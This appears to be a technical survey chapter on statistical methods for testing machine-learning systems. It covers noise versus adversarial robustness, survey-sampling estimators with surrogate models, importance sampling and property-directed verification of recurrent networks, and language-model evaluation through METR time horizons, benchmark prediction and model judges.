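Zhang, Wang and colleagues accept probabilistic robustness as a practical measure but question whether it needs its own training methods. In their experiments, training against attacks also improved performance under random noise, while training on noise gave almost no protection against strong attacks. Three of their CIFAR-10 networks show the pattern, with uniform noise of size 0.03:

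| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Correct under noise, if correct when clean | Product of the two | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 92.6% | 0.0% |
| On uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 93.3% | 0.0% |
| Against PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 83.5% | 46.34% |

The network trained against PGD has the best score under noise only because PRBench leaves out images that a network already gets wrong without noise. The fourth column, which is not in the paper, includes them (it ignores the few wrong labels that noise corrects). By this count, the network trained on noise is about ten percentage points better. For noise of size 0.12, the network trained against PGD is better, with a product of 79.5% compared with 66.4% for noise training.

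This also explains an apparent conflict with Wang, Webb and Rainforth, who count all images. With noise of about 8/255, their noise-trained network classified 92.4% of test images correctly, and their PGD-trained network 88.1%. An engineer concerned only with mild sensor noise would therefore lose some accuracy by training against attacks instead, because errors on clean images count too.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, try to combine the two approaches. They train on attack images but give the most extreme ones less weight, and derive this method from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. The bound includes a divergence between two distributions and a normalising constant, but these terms cancel when written out, so the failure rate is at most the average loss under random noise divided by the smallest loss a misclassified image can have. For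 the usual cross-entropy loss, that minimum is at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so an average loss of 0.0069 guarantees a failure rate of at most 1%. The objective is therefore the same as in noise training, and the weighted attack images are another way to estimate its gradient.

Whether a low failure rate is enough depends on who chooses the inputs. A low failure rate is a sensible goal for a hospital scanner, where worst-case training could reduce the accuracy that patients need. A public image filter needs a stronger guarantee, because people with a reason to evade it can keep searching until they find a failure. Many systems face both noise and attackers, and these need two separate claims, each with its own evidence.

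### Claims and guarantees

| Claim | Quantity | Guarantee that fits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known random noise rarely causes an error | Failure rate under that noise | Pass-or-fail test on samples | Other kinds of noise, attackers |
| No attacker can cause an error in the ball | Largest score difference in the ball | Sound verification | Changes outside the ball, rounding |
| An attacker is unlikely to succeed, where verification is infeasible | Strict radius, estimated | None; a surrogate and strong attacks give evidence | Rare failures, better attacks |
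| One base classifier is better than another for smoothing | Failure rate under the smoothing noise | Pass-or-fail test with that noise | The base classifier's own strict radius |
| The smoothed classifier keeps its label | Probability of the most common label | Smoothing certificate | Wrong labels, abstentions, larger changes |
| Most confident predictions are strictly robust | Share of them with a failure nearby | Sampled inputs with a sound verifier as oracle | Unusual inputs, shifts in the data |
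| A named attack rarely succeeds | Its success rate over the population | Pass-or-fail test on attack outputs | Every other attack |

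## Can a learned model be used without having to trust it?

To run a pass-or-fail test, the tester must know whether each output is right. The tester already knows the correct label for a digit with a little added noise, but a doctor may have to read every new X-ray. A tester who can pay for only 400 labels may want a surrogate model that predicts failures on thousands of unlabelled images, even if some of its predictions are wrong. Survey statisticians have argued since the 1930s about how far to rely on such predictions. One of their methods uses a surrogate but keeps the estimated failure rate right on average even if the surrogate is poor.

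### Design-based, model-based and model-assisted inference

Suppose a statistical office wants to know the average spending of a country's firms but can question only a few hundred. In design-based inference, the office treats each firm's spending as a fixed, unknown number. The only randomness comes from drawing the sample, using probabilities the office chose. Jerzy Neyman laid the foundations of this approach in 1934. *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice* (Rao, 2011) recounts that Neyman wanted confidence intervals whose error frequency stays within a preset limit "whatever the unknown properties of the finite population". Pass-or-fail tests of a network are also design-based. Their guarantees hold for any network because the tester controls how the sample is drawn.

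In model-based inference, the office assumes a model of how the population's values arise, for example that spending is proportional to the number of employees, apart from random variation. It fits the model to the sample and predicts the spending of the firms outside the sample. The calculation treats the sample as fixed and the randomness as coming from the assumed model. Counting failures on a surrogate instead of the real system is similar, because the accuracy of the answer depends on the accuracy of the surrogate.

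Model-assisted inference also starts from predictions, but it uses the random sample to estimate their average error and subtracts it. According to *Big Data and model-based survey sampling* (Deldossi and Tommasi, 2020), the model motivates the choice of estimator, while the sampling remains the only source of randomness.

Even design-based inference involves an assumption about the world. *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort, 2025) points out that such inference usually assumes a unit's answer doesn't depend on who else is in the sample. The corresponding requirement in network testing is that the system carry nothing over from one run to the next.

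### Slightly wrong models

In 1983, Morris Hansen, William Madow and Benjamin Tepping published a simulation that became the standard argument against relying on models in survey sampling. A small error in the model led to an important bias in a model-based estimator (Valliant, 2022, *The Evolution of the Use of Models in Survey Sampling*). The simulation had no missing answers and selected units in a way that a model-based analysis may normally ignore, so neither nonresponse nor the selection method could explain the bias. Rao concludes that model-based methods may perform very poorly in large samples if the model is even slightly wrong.

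An invented example shows why a large sample makes this worse. Suppose that a firm with x employees spends 1 + 2x on average, in thousands, with a standard deviation of 5. The office overlooks the constant 1 and assumes that spending is proportional to x. The average firm has 10 employees, so the true average spending is 21. The office samples large firms more often, and the firms in its sample average 20 employees and a spending of 41. The fitted ratio is 41/20 = 2.05, which gives an estimate of 20.5 for the population. The bias of 0.5 stays the same as the sample grows, but the standard error shrinks:

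| Firms in the sample | Standard error | Bias | 95% intervals that contain the true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 83% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 48% |
| 400 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 2% |

This would be hard to detect from the data. If the firm sizes in the sample have a standard deviation of 10, the usual 5% test for a constant term would miss it more than half the time, even with 400 firms. A design-based estimate avoids the bias by weighting each firm by the inverse of its probability of selection, which the office knows.

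### The model-based reply

Discussants criticised the 1983 paper when it appeared, and Valliant criticised it in a textbook on model-based sampling that he co-wrote in 2000. He mainly argued that a statistician should judge an estimate by the sample actually drawn, not by the average over all samples that could have been drawn.

Suppose that spending really is proportional to size, at 2 per employee, so the true average is 20. The office draws a simple random sample of 100 firms, which by chance average 12 employees instead of 10, so their average spending is about 24. If firm sizes have a standard deviation of 10, the usual 95% interval extends about 4 to either side, and in samples like this one it would miss the true average about half the time. Over all possible samples, the interval still contains the true average 95% of the time. But the office knows that the average firm has 10 employees,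 so it can tell that this sample is unbalanced. The model-based estimate corrects for this by multiplying the sample's spending per employee by 10, and 24/12 × 10 is exactly 20.

*Conditional Coverage Properties of Finite Population Confidence Intervals* (1985) examined this effect with 10,000 simple random samples of 32 units from each of six populations. It plots the failure rate of 95% intervals against the sample average of the known variable, which is the firm's size in the example. The results also count against the model-based side, because intervals with standard errors from ordinary regression theory were "hopelessly unreliable".

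Later defences of models accept much of Hansen's criticism. *To model or not to model?* (2004) recommends models that make weak assumptions and account for the sample design. *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm* (2022) argues that a Bayesian model for a survey should also give good results over repeated samples.

The case for using models is weaker when testing a network than when conducting a survey. Valliant argues that survey statisticians cannot avoid models because some people refuse to answer and others are missing from the lists used to draw samples. A network answers every query, and the tester can set the sampling probabilities exactly. Models are harder to avoid when the sample contains few or no relevant cases. Rao considers them vital for estimates about small areas, and a tester faces the same problem when estimating how often a network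 fails on a rare kind of image.

### The difference estimator

The simplest model-assisted method is the difference estimator. Let Z_i be 1 if the system fails on input i and 0 otherwise, and let Ẑ_i be the surrogate's prediction of Z_i. The tester has N inputs and obtains true labels for a simple random sample of n of them. The estimated failure rate is

(1/N) · Σ Ẑ_i over all N inputs + (1/n) · Σ (Z_i − Ẑ_i) over the n labelled inputs.

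The first part is the surrogate's own answer, and the second corrects it by the average residual.

For example, suppose a surrogate predicts that a network will fail on 4,000 of 100,000 images, or 4%. The tester labels 400 randomly chosen images and finds that the surrogate missed a failure on eight of them (2%) and raised a false alarm on two (0.5%). The true failure rate is therefore probably about 1.5 percentage points higher than predicted, so the corrected estimate is 5.5%.

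Each residual is 1 for a missed failure, −1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise. The variance of the residuals is 0.02 + 0.005 − 0.015² = 0.0248, so the standard error is √(0.0248/400), or about 0.8 percentage points. With the labels alone, an estimate of 5.5% has a standard error of √(0.055 × 0.945/400), or about 1.1 points. Without a surrogate, the tester would need about 840 labels to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

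The correction also deals with unbalanced samples, the problem that Valliant raises. In a typical sample of 400, the surrogate would predict 16 failures. Suppose this sample instead contains 20 predicted failures, of which 18 are real, and the same eight missed failures. The labels alone give a failure rate of 26/400, or 6.5%. The difference estimator still gives 5.5%, because it takes the share of predicted failures from all 100,000 images.

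The estimate is right on average for any surrogate chosen beforehand. If the surrogate's answer is too low by some amount, the average residual in a random sample is expected to equal that amount. A surrogate that predicts failure on every image gives 100% − 94.5% = 5.5%, with the same standard error as the labels alone. But a bad surrogate can add noise. If the surrogate predicted failure on a random 4% of the images, the standard error would rise to 1.5 points, and the tester would do better without it. One remedy is to multiply the predictions by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen according to how well they match the labels. A factor of 0 gives the plain average of the labels.

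The guarantee improves less than the standard error does. To get an upper limit at 99.9% confidence, the tester can apply the exact binomial bound to the eight missed failures, add the surrogate's 4% and ignore the false alarms. This gives a limit of just over 9%, compared with about 10% from the labels alone.

As with the fresh sample for DeepPAC's margin, the labelled images must not be used to train the surrogate. Otherwise, a flexible surrogate could memorise all 400 labels. Its residuals on those images and the resulting correction would then be zero, and the tester would report the surrogate's own answer with a standard error of zero. Zhang, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning*, state that the difference estimator is exactly unbiased if the surrogate was trained beforehand on other data. They also give formulas for a population in which one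 unit has the value 1, the rest have the value 0, and only one other unit resembles the exceptional one. With 101 units and a sample of 40, the true average is 0.0099. A nearest-neighbour method trained on random halves of the sample puts the average of the unsampled units too low by 0.008. Correcting it with residuals from the whole sample, including the units it was trained on, leaves it too low by 0.005. Using residuals only from units left out of training removes the bias.

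The correction works because a failure rate is an average. The strict radius depends on the worst image in the ball, so a tester has no similar way to correct a poor surrogate's estimate of it.

### How many labels does a surrogate save?

In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) measured the savings on a range of image-classification tasks. They tested a version of CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and used a larger version as the surrogate. The larger network's confidence in the smaller network's label served as the predicted probability that the label was correct. In machine learning, the difference estimator for an average is also called prediction-powered inference. The surrogate can be any source of predictions, including a language model that grades another model's answers.

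They compared the difference estimator with stratified sampling, which uses the surrogate before any labelling. The tester sorts the images into groups with similar predicted probabilities (ten groups in these experiments) and labels the same share of each. This prevents the sample from containing too many easy or difficult images. In theory, stratified sampling never does worse than simple random sampling, apart from small rounding effects. The reduction in labels needed ranged from none on one data set to about fivefold on photographs of cars and tenfold on CIFAR-10.

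The difference estimator did about as well as stratified sampling, but only after calibration, which adjusts the surrogate's probabilities to match observed frequencies. Without calibration, it was substantially worse than the plain average on some tasks. Fogliato and colleagues calibrated the surrogate on half of each data set, which requires far more labels than the hundred or so their method is meant to require. A tester who starts without labels should therefore expect smaller savings from the difference estimator. Calibration made no difference to stratified sampling with equal shares, the method Fogliato and colleagues recommend, and adding the difference estimator to that method brought practically no further gain.

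How many labels the surrogate saves depends on how well it predicts individual failures. If it is perfectly calibrated, the ratio of the difference estimator's mean squared error to that of the plain average equals the share of the variance in outcomes that the surrogate cannot explain. To cut the number of labels to a tenth, the surrogate must therefore explain 90% of the variance. If failures are rare, it would have to catch about nine in ten of them with hardly any false alarms. A surrogate that misses half of the failures can at best halve the number of labels.

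National statistical offices report similar gains. *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (Barragán, Pérez-Bote and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation with a population of 1,000 and samples of 100. The outcome depended on two variables, but the prediction used only one of them. The mean squared error was still only 41% to 44% of the usual weighted estimate's, and bias made up a negligible part of it. Omitting the variable did little harm here because every unit had the same chance of selection and the fitted line had an intercept, so its errors averaged zero in each sample. In the example with the firms, large firms were more likely to be selected and the line had to pass through zero.

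Barragán and colleagues estimate the error of their predictions by splitting the sample into training and test parts 1,000 times and refitting the model each time. With only two of the 100 units in the test part, the estimated error was useless because its standard deviation was about 3.5 times its average. With 30 units, the standard deviation fell to about a fifth of the average.

### Importance sampling guided by a surrogate

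When failures are rare, testers can use a surrogate to focus tests on inputs where failure seems likely. Survey statisticians do something similar when they sample large towns more often than small ones and then use weights to correct for the imbalance.

Let p(x) be the probability of input x under the test distribution and q(x) the probability with which the tester actually draws it. Importance sampling multiplies each result by the weight p(x)/q(x) and takes the average. Inputs that the tester draws ten times too often count one tenth as much. The estimate is right on average because

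Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · Z(x) = Σ p(x) · Z(x),

where Z(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over all inputs. The right-hand side is the failure rate. The equation requires q(x) to be above zero for every input on which the system can fail. It doesn't require the surrogate to be accurate.

Suppose a surrogate flags 1% of the test distribution as risky. The network fails on 10% of the flagged inputs and on no others, so the true failure rate is 0.1%. The tester runs 1,000 tests, choosing a flagged input with probability one half each time. Flagged inputs have a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the rest 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. About 50 tests will fail, and the estimate is 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.1%. Its standard error is 0.014 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for 1,000 plain samples. Plain sampling would need about 53,000 tests for the same precision.

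Suppose the network also fails on a region that makes up 0.1% of the test distribution and that the surrogate does not flag. The true failure rate is then 0.2%. About half of the tests go to unflagged inputs, and the chance that none of them lands in this region is 60%. The tester then reports about 0.1%, half the true rate, with a small standard error and no sign of a problem. If one test lands there, its weight of 1.98 raises the estimate to about 0.3%. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but most single runs give one that is too low. Plain sampling with 1,000 tests would miss the region only 37% of the time.

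This gets worse as the tester relies more on the surrogate. If only 1% of the tests go to unflagged inputs, 99% of runs miss the region. In the remaining runs, the tester usually finds one failure there, which has a weight of 99 and raises the estimate to about 10%. If no tests go to unflagged inputs, the estimate is too low even on average, and more tests would not help.

Fogliato and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem in their tests of Neyman allocation, which assigns more labels to groups whose results are expected to vary more. They used the surrogate to predict that variation. On Pascal VOC 2007, a set of labelled photographs, the surrogate was confident that the network was right on one group of images, so that group received few labels even though its results varied considerably. With uncalibrated predictions, Neyman allocation was sometimes less precise than simple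 random sampling.

A common safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the tests from the original test distribution. If that share is one half, no weight can exceed 2, so one rare failure cannot distort the estimate as much. The tester can also use the exact binomial bound on the unflagged inputs. In the example, 500 unflagged inputs without a failure exclude, at 99.9% confidence, a failure rate above 1.4% among them, which is far above the estimate of 0.1%. Lowering this limit takes more tests on unflagged inputs, about as many as without a surrogate, because the surrogate only makes it easier to measure the failures it predicts.

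### Property-directed verification

A tester can also use a surrogate to search for errors and then check each suspected error on the real system, as DeepPAC does with its candidate adversarial images. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) also uses each false alarm to improve the surrogate.

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal state after each one. The networks in this work accept or reject the whole sequence, and the specification defines which sequences they may accept. For example, XML marks up text with opening and closing tags, so a network that recognises valid XML should never accept a document in which an opening tag has no later closing tag.

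The surrogate is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them after each symbol. The specification is an automaton too, so a standard algorithm can check exactly whether the surrogate accepts a forbidden sequence. Property-directed verification repeats four steps:

1. Run the network on chosen sequences and build a small automaton that agrees with all of its answers so far. (The method is L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987.)
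2. Check whether the automaton accepts any forbidden sequence.
3. If it does, run the network on that sequence. If the network accepts it too, report an error. Otherwise, use the disagreement to refine the automaton, and start again.
4. If the automaton accepts no forbidden sequence, draw random sequences and look for one that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. If there is one, use it to refine the automaton. If a large enough sample contains none, report that the network satisfies the specification.

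A reported error is always real. The verdict "satisfied" means that, with confidence 1 − η, less than a fraction ε of random sequences are both forbidden and accepted by the network. The proof resembles the one for DeepPAC. The automaton rejects every forbidden sequence, so it disagrees with the network whenever the network accepts one, and the last step bounds how often the two disagree.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues account for the repeated rounds of sampling by enlarging the sample each time. They limit the error probability to η/2 in the first round, η/4 in the second, and so on, so the total never exceeds η.

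They compared the method with pure sampling and with a two-stage method that first extracts an automaton from the network and then checks it. They generated 30 random automata, trained a network to imitate each one, and wrote 138 specifications that a perfect imitation would satisfy. Both ε and η were 0.0005, and each run had a limit of ten minutes:

| Method | Specifications with an error found | Average time | Average length of the sequence found | Average runs of the network |
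|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 122 of 138 | 92 seconds | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extraction, then checking | 30 of 138 | 444 seconds | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed verification | 109 of 138 | 21 seconds | 11 | 28,318 |

The two-stage method did worst because it spent its time building an accurate surrogate. Its final automata had 319 states on average, compared with 26 for property-directed verification. Pure sampling found the most errors, but took more than four times as long as property-directed verification and ran the network ten times as often.

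The difference in speed is probably due largely to the stopping rule. The printed formula requires pure sampling to draw about 16.6 million error-free samples before reporting "satisfied", whereas the zero-failure bound requires only about 15,200. At the average speed in the table, 16.6 million samples would take about an hour and a half, so the 16 runs that found no error must have reached the time limit if they followed this formula. They would account for about 70 seconds of the 92-second average. The runs that found an error would then have averaged about 25 seconds, close to the average for property-directed verification. If pure sampling had required fewer samples, it would have been faster but might have found fewer errors.

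The surrogate had a clearer advantage in explaining errors. In one case the network wrongly accepted the sequence a, b, c, e, e, and the automaton contained a loop over the first four symbols. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the loop up to 100 times before the final e, and the network wrongly accepted every resulting sequence. They found such families for 81 of the 109 errors, and an engineer can learn much more from a family than from a random sequence of 111 symbols.

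They also trained seven networks to recognise chains of contact between people, using records from places such as a hospital and a school, and checked whether the networks accepted contacts that had never taken place. All three methods found an error in every network. Pure sampling and property-directed verification both took about half a second on average, while the two-stage method took almost 11 minutes. The property-directed automata had only two states each, too few to describe a network of contacts but enough to find a sequence worth testing.

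In the comparison on 138 specifications, pure sampling found errors for at least 13 on which property-directed verification found none. Property-directed verification took 21 seconds on average, so at most four of its runs can have reached the ten-minute limit. It must therefore have reported "satisfied" in at least nine cases where pure sampling found an error. These verdicts may still be correct, because they allow errors on up to 0.05% of random sequences, and pure sampling often ran long enough to find rarer errors.

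## How does the same choice arise in evaluating language models?

A large language model generates text in reply to a text prompt. It is far bigger than the networks that verifiers can handle, and a change to a prompt has no natural unit like the grey level. Evaluators therefore rely mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. They can report the share that the language model gets right, as PROVERO does for images in a ball, or they can fit a simpler function to the results, as DeepPAC does, and report a number taken from that function.

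### A benchmark average

If a language model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, its score is 80%, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 77.5% to 82.5%. Like the binomial bounds for a perturbation ball, this calculation needs no assumption about how the language model produces its answers, but it does need independent questions. Suppose the benchmark consists of 100 passages with ten questions each, and the language model gets all ten questions on a passage either right or wrong. The 1,000 answers then contain only 100 independent results, and the standard error is 4 percentage points.

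The interval covers only questions drawn in the same way as the 1,000. For many benchmarks that population is hypothetical, because the authors wrote the questions instead of drawing them at random from a larger pool. A score of 80% on school chemistry doesn't bound the error rate on a pharmacist's questions. The average score is also a poor measure of how hard a task the language model can manage, because adding easy questions raises the score. A fitted curve can measure this if it has the right shape.

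### The curve behind METR's time horizon

The best-known score of this kind is the 50% time horizon, which Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced with colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the time humans typically take for tasks that a language model completes half the time. The researchers found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

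The horizon is measured in human working time. As METR (2026) points out, a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that a language model can work alone for four hours, and when a model can do a task, it usually finishes much faster than a person would.

METR runs the language model several times on each task and records successes and failures. It then fits this curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a human time t:

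p = σ(β · (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The curve has two unknowns, h and β. At t = h the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the values that make the recorded results most probable, and gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β).

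For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the fit gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These two horizons imply a curve with a slope of about 0.6, on which the success rate is 91% for a 15-minute task, 70% for a three-hour task and 37% for a 30-hour task.

The curve is a surrogate that misses much about individual tasks. METR's web page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. The curve predicts 50% success on tasks of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest. So 50% is roughly right as an average over these tasks but a poor prediction for most single tasks.

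METR's fit has no margin like DeepPAC's. Its confidence intervals come from a bootstrap, which draws new sets of task families, tasks and attempts from the existing data and refits the curve to each set. The intervals account for chance in which tasks are in the suite, but not for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape, because every refit uses the same formula.

### What METR's March 2026 note changed

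In March, METR (2026) examined how much the results depend on the analysis, after a mistake was found in the fitting program. Until 3 March, the program had subtracted a penalty proportional to β² from the quantity it was maximising, which made every curve too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong language models, and removing the penalty lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. The penalty had also lowered 80% horizons for all models.

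Easy tasks cause a second problem. Failing a task on which the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as failing a task with even odds. Language models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and those failures flatten the whole fitted curve. METR tested this by changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, a change that could never lower a benchmark average, but the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

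The note then compares the published curve with other reasonable ones. METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and checked its predictions for the missing family. A logistic curve with a single slope shared by all language models predicted best, so fitting a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information. With the shared slope, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

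The choice of tasks matters as much. About 15% of the suite is public, and removing those tasks lowers the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from a handful of research-engineering tasks on which the model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. The drop is more likely due to the large effect that a few long tasks have on the estimate.

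The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempt times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks that look longest are therefore likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest systems. To gauge the effect, METR added noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. It warns that the correction is very uncertain and that the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

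| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Published curve, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Perfect results on all tasks under 15 minutes | about 9 h |
| One slope for all language models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

All of these values lie inside the published 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours, which *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported in April. But every alternative in the table is lower than the published figure, so 12 hours is probably too high for the middle of the plausible range.

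### Why estimates above 16 hours are unreliable

The 50% point can be estimated well only if the suite has plenty of tasks on both sides of that point. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. No task takes longer than 30 hours.

With a slope of 0.6, the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 falls to 20% success for tasks of about 120 hours, four times the length of the longest task in the data. The data cover most of the left half of the curve but very little of the right half. The formula determines the rest of the fitted curve, and failures on one-minute tasks can change its slope. The upper end of the confidence interval, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of any task the language model attempted.

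When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it put a notice on the page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. The pass-or-fail results remain valid, but converting them into hours becomes unreliable in that range, for the same reason that DeepPAC's surrogate can be inaccurate in the corners of a ball.

The same difficulty arose with a different task suite. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does without writing out intermediate reasoning. Astra scored close to the maximum on the suite, so the paper gives only a range for its time horizon, from 8 minutes to an hour. The same researchers had earlier extrapolated from data up to April 2026. Their median forecast was that no-CoT time horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and even the low end of Astra's range is above that.

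### Newer results

In a further METR update published on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities still grow exponentially, but language models do worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The longer tasks should raise the 16-hour limit, although people have only estimated how long the new tasks take.

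Two independent analyses have tested whether human time is a good scale for difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, replacing the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. On this curve, difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By this measure, the recent doublings, all well above 30 minutes, represent larger gains in ability than the doublings between GPT-4's 4 minutes and 30 minutes.

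The trend in METR's time horizons is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the individual horizons are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post with published code, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole analysis, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes half as long as METR estimates, every horizon halves, but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time, and could arise if, for example, METR assigned its best people to the hardest tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

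One can also report success rates without the curve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does this for coding agents on the company's own research tasks, grouped by length. From March to October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These are averages for particular groups of tasks and need no extrapolation to longer ones. However, they depend heavily on the mix of tasks, since agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Researchers may also hand over different tasks as the agents improve, which would account for part of the rise.

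In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these figures to attack the time horizon. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that horizons on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times longer. The gap is real, but it is partly a difference in units. METR times people who are new to the task, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. A tenfold adjustment would leave a factor of three or four. He also derives his benchmark figures from a general capability index and its past relation to the horizon, not from METR measurements, so he is comparing real work with an extrapolation from a second surrogate.

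### Predicting a full benchmark from a few questions

Running a language model on tens of thousands of questions takes a lot of computing, and several groups have tried to predict the full score from a small subset. Many of them use item response theory, which comes from educational testing. A common version gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question j a difficulty b_j and a discrimination a_j, and assumes that

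P(correct answer) = σ(a_j · (θ − b_j)).

METR's curve belongs to the same family. It uses the logarithm of the time humans take on a task as the difficulty, and it has a slope for each language model instead of a discrimination for each task. In benchmark prediction, the difficulties come from the recorded answers of earlier language models. A new model answers perhaps 100 questions, the evaluator estimates its ability from those answers, and the formula predicts its answers to the rest.

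In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) found that 100 selected questions could estimate a score on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with about 14,000 questions, to within about two percentage points on average. If the true score were 70%, 100 random questions would give an average error of 3.7 points, and reducing the error to two points would take about 330. In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) reduced six benchmarks to less than 3% of their combined size and reconstructed the overall score with a typical error below one point.

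*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025), by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, tested 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks. Most did worse than a simple method that draws the questions at random and uses regression to predict the missing answers from those of earlier language models. Careful selection of questions therefore seems to matter less than the earlier work assumed.

They also found that every method depends on the new language model being similar to the earlier ones. When it was more accurate than any of them, the predictions got much worse, and no existing method consistently beat the simple average of a random sample. Item response theory shows why. A stronger language model will differ from the earlier ones on the questions they all failed, but for those questions the data show only that the difficulty is high. The best-fitting difficulty is infinite, so any finite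 value comes from the evaluator's assumptions.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt propose correcting the predictions by their average error on the sampled questions, much as the difference estimator does. This method consistently beat the random-sample average, even for more accurate language models, but only modestly. An evaluator adding another mid-range system to a leaderboard can reasonably use a prediction. For a system that may be the best so far, the random sample is safer, and a correction of this kind can slightly reduce its error.

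### Language models as judges

Many tasks have no answer key, so people have to decide whether a reply is good. Evaluators often use another language model as the judge instead. The judge is a surrogate for the human labels, and it has its own biases, such as favoring answers in its own style. A small set of human labels can remove the bias, as in the survey methods that Fogliato and colleagues applied to image classifiers. The remaining question is how many human labels the judge saves.

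In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the language model it evaluates, no such correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, the reduction was even smaller.

A hypothetical example with yes-or-no questions shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the language model and the judge are each right on 90% of questions and are never wrong on the same one. They then disagree on 20% of questions. The language model is wrong in half of these disagreements and the judge is wrong in the other half, so a disagreement doesn't indicate which of them made the mistake.

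If the evaluator counts each disagreement as a failure and corrects with the difference estimator, the residual is −1 on the 10% of questions where the judge is wrong and 0 elsewhere. Its variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, the same as the variance of the failures, so using the judge does not reduce the number of labels needed. If the evaluator instead counts each disagreement as half a failure, the residuals are +0.5 on 10% of questions and −0.5 on another 10%, and the variance falls to 0.05. The evaluator then needs 556 labels instead of 1,000, a reduction by a factor of 1.8. In this setting the factor is always twice the language model's accuracy, so it approaches two only as that accuracy approaches 100%.

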